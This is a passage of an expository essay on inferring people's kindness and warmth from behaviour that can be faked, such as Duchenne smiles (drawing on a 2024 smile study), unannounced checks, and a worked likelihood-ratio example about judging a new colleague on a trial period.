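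Checking fell from 78% of people in private to 69% with an audience, so not checking was already partly a performance. If the audience didn't make anybody start checking, about three in ten of those who didn't check in public (9 of the 31 in every 100) would have checked in private. People also checked less in public when the choice was whether to punish the cheat, although observers didn't trust punishers more for not checking.

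Dependability is even easier to fake outside a laboratory. Someone who wants to seem dependable can find out from a mutual friend that Saturday's job will take half an hour, then agree to help without asking how long it will take. Agreeing quickly is better evidence if he couldn't have known, and better still if the job turns out to be long and he stays.

### Smiles and other details people do not control

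Some observers ignore what people choose to do and watch for details that people reveal unintentionally. The best-known example is the Duchenne smile, named after the nineteenth-century French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne. Like a polite smile, it pulls up the corners of the mouth, but it also tightens the muscle around the eyes, which lifts the cheeks and often wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. Psychologists long took it as a sign that the person felt pleasure.

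But people can pose a Duchenne smile. Witkower, Tian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Smile variation leaks personality and increases the accuracy of interpersonal judgments* that an earlier study found Duchenne smiles in about 45% of women's photographs in a college yearbook, although few people enjoy having their picture taken.

A posed smile could still reveal something about the person. Witkower and colleagues suggest that warm people may smile more naturally on request because they have had more practice. They photographed 303 students at a Canadian university smiling as they normally would for a picture, and the students rated their own personalities. A computer program then measured how strongly each student used seven facial movements.

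Of the 28 traits and moods in the study, aggression, warmth, conscientiousness, arrogance and trustworthiness were most closely related to the smiles. For each of these, the seven movements together explained 5% to 7% of the differences between students, or 3% to 4% after a correction for using seven measures at once. Choosing the five strongest results out of 28 probably made the relationships look somewhat stronger than they are.

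About half the students posed a Duchenne smile, and each extra point of self-rated warmth on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of posing one by 1.42. Suppose an observer wants to know whether someone is one standard deviation above average in warmth or one below. On these figures, the warmer person would pose a Duchenne smile about 59% of the time and the colder person about 43%. The likelihood ratio is 1.35, so a Duchenne smile raises the probability that the person is the warmer one from 50% to 57%.

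After a strict correction for the number of tests, the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth was still related to all five traits, but the muscle around the eyes was related to only two.

Witkower and colleagues then asked 987 people to judge the students from photographs. Each observer saw 100 faces, either all smiling or all neutral. For aggression, the coefficient linking observers' ratings to the students' own was 0.014 for neutral faces and 0.029 for smiling ones, where zero would mean no link. For conscientiousness, it rose from 0.016 to 0.042. Both improvements are tiny. For warmth, the trait closest to friendliness, the coefficient was 0.042 for neutral faces and 0.035 for smiling ones, which is no improvement but too small a difference to count as a real decline.

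Accuracy in this study also means agreement with what the students said about themselves. If a cold student thinks he is warm and smiles broadly, an observer who judges him warm because of the smile counts as accurate.

The students had nothing to gain from a particular kind of smile. They would have something to gain on a dating site or a company's website, because people find Duchenne smiles more trustworthy even when they are posed, and anyone who learns this can practise narrowing their eyes. Behaviour that needs constant attention should be harder to fake. A guest can arrange his face for a photograph more easily than he can look interested for a whole evening. But a bored look may come from a bad night's sleep, so the observer should see it on several evenings before attributing it to the guest's character.

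### Criteria people do not know

People can't tailor their behaviour to a check if they don't know which behaviour will be checked. Suppose an unkind applicant has the patience to be charming to six of the ten people he meets on the day of his interview, while a kind applicant would be pleasant to nine. If both have heard that the manager always asks the receptionist, both will be pleasant to her, so her good opinion is no evidence of kindness. If the manager instead asks one of the ten at random, a good report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of kindness, and a bad report has a ratio of 4 in favour of unkindness. To be sure of a good report, the unkind applicant would have to charm all ten people, which is much harder for him.

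Choosing at random whom to ask is safer than always asking the same unexpected person, because applicants are likely to find out who that person is. Neither method works well against someone who is determined to charm everybody he meets for one day. Applicants also can't object to a criterion they have never heard of. If one of the ten people dislikes foreign accents, the manager may turn down kind applicants for years without finding out why.

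### Judging a new colleague

Nadia has joined a team on a three-month trial, and her colleague Tom wonders whether she is kind. She greets everyone warmly and has offered to help the team leader with a presentation. Tom happens to meet a former intern from Nadia's last firm, who tells him that Nadia kept helping her look for work long after the internship ended.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all newcomers are kind. Among people with no special wish to impress anyone, 90% of kind people and 30% of others greet their colleagues warmly, 60% and 20% would offer to help with the presentation, and 40% and 10% would keep helping the intern. The likelihood ratios are 3, 3 and 4, which multiply to 36, so Tom would be 97% sure that Nadia is kind.

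But Nadia is on trial. Suppose 60% of newcomers on trial, kind or not, are so eager to impress the team that they would greet everyone and offer to help in any case. Then 96% of kind newcomers and 72% of others greet people warmly, a ratio of 1.33. Similarly, 84% of kind newcomers and 68% of others offer to help, a ratio of 1.24. If Tom multiplies these ratios by the ratio of 4 for the intern, he gets 6.6 and is 87% sure that Nadia is kind.

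He is still counting the same motive twice. Of 1,000 kind newcomers, 600 have the wish to impress, and all of them greet people warmly and offer to help. Of the other 400, 90% greet people warmly and 60% of those also offer to help, which adds 216 for a total of 816. Of 1,000 newcomers who aren't kind, 600 do both because of the wish and 24 do both without it, for a total of 624. The ratio for the two acts together is therefore 816 to 624, or 1.31.

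| How Tom counts the evidence | Greeting and offer together | Intern's story | All three | Probability that Nadia is kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trial | 9 | 4 | 36 | 97% |
| Allows for the trial, but treats the greeting and the offer as independent | 1.65 | 4 | 6.6 | 87% |
| Allows for one wish behind both | 1.31 | 4 | 5.2 | 84% |

The greeting and the offer together are slightly weaker evidence of kindness than the greeting alone, which had a ratio of 1.33. The greeting raises the probability that Nadia wants to impress people from 60% to 71%, and the offer raises it to 83%. As this probability rises, Tom can learn less about her kindness from what she does for the team.

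Tom would learn little from more warm greetings, as with the guest seen at five parties. But the intern's story keeps its full value, because the trial can't have caused something Nadia did at her last firm. If Nadia had told the story herself, her wish to impress the team could also explain why she told it. Tom also learns nothing new if three colleagues tell him that Nadia is kind and all three are thinking of the presentation.

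To check whether two observations share a cause, Tom can ask whether removing one motive would have prevented both. In Nadia's case, he can also wait for the trial to end. If her wish to impress the team ends with it, a warm greeting the following week has its original likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that she is kind from 84% to 94%, while a curt one lowers it to 43%. Tom should be less confident of either figure if the team leader has just announced that she is looking for a deputy, because Nadia may then have a new reason to impress the team.
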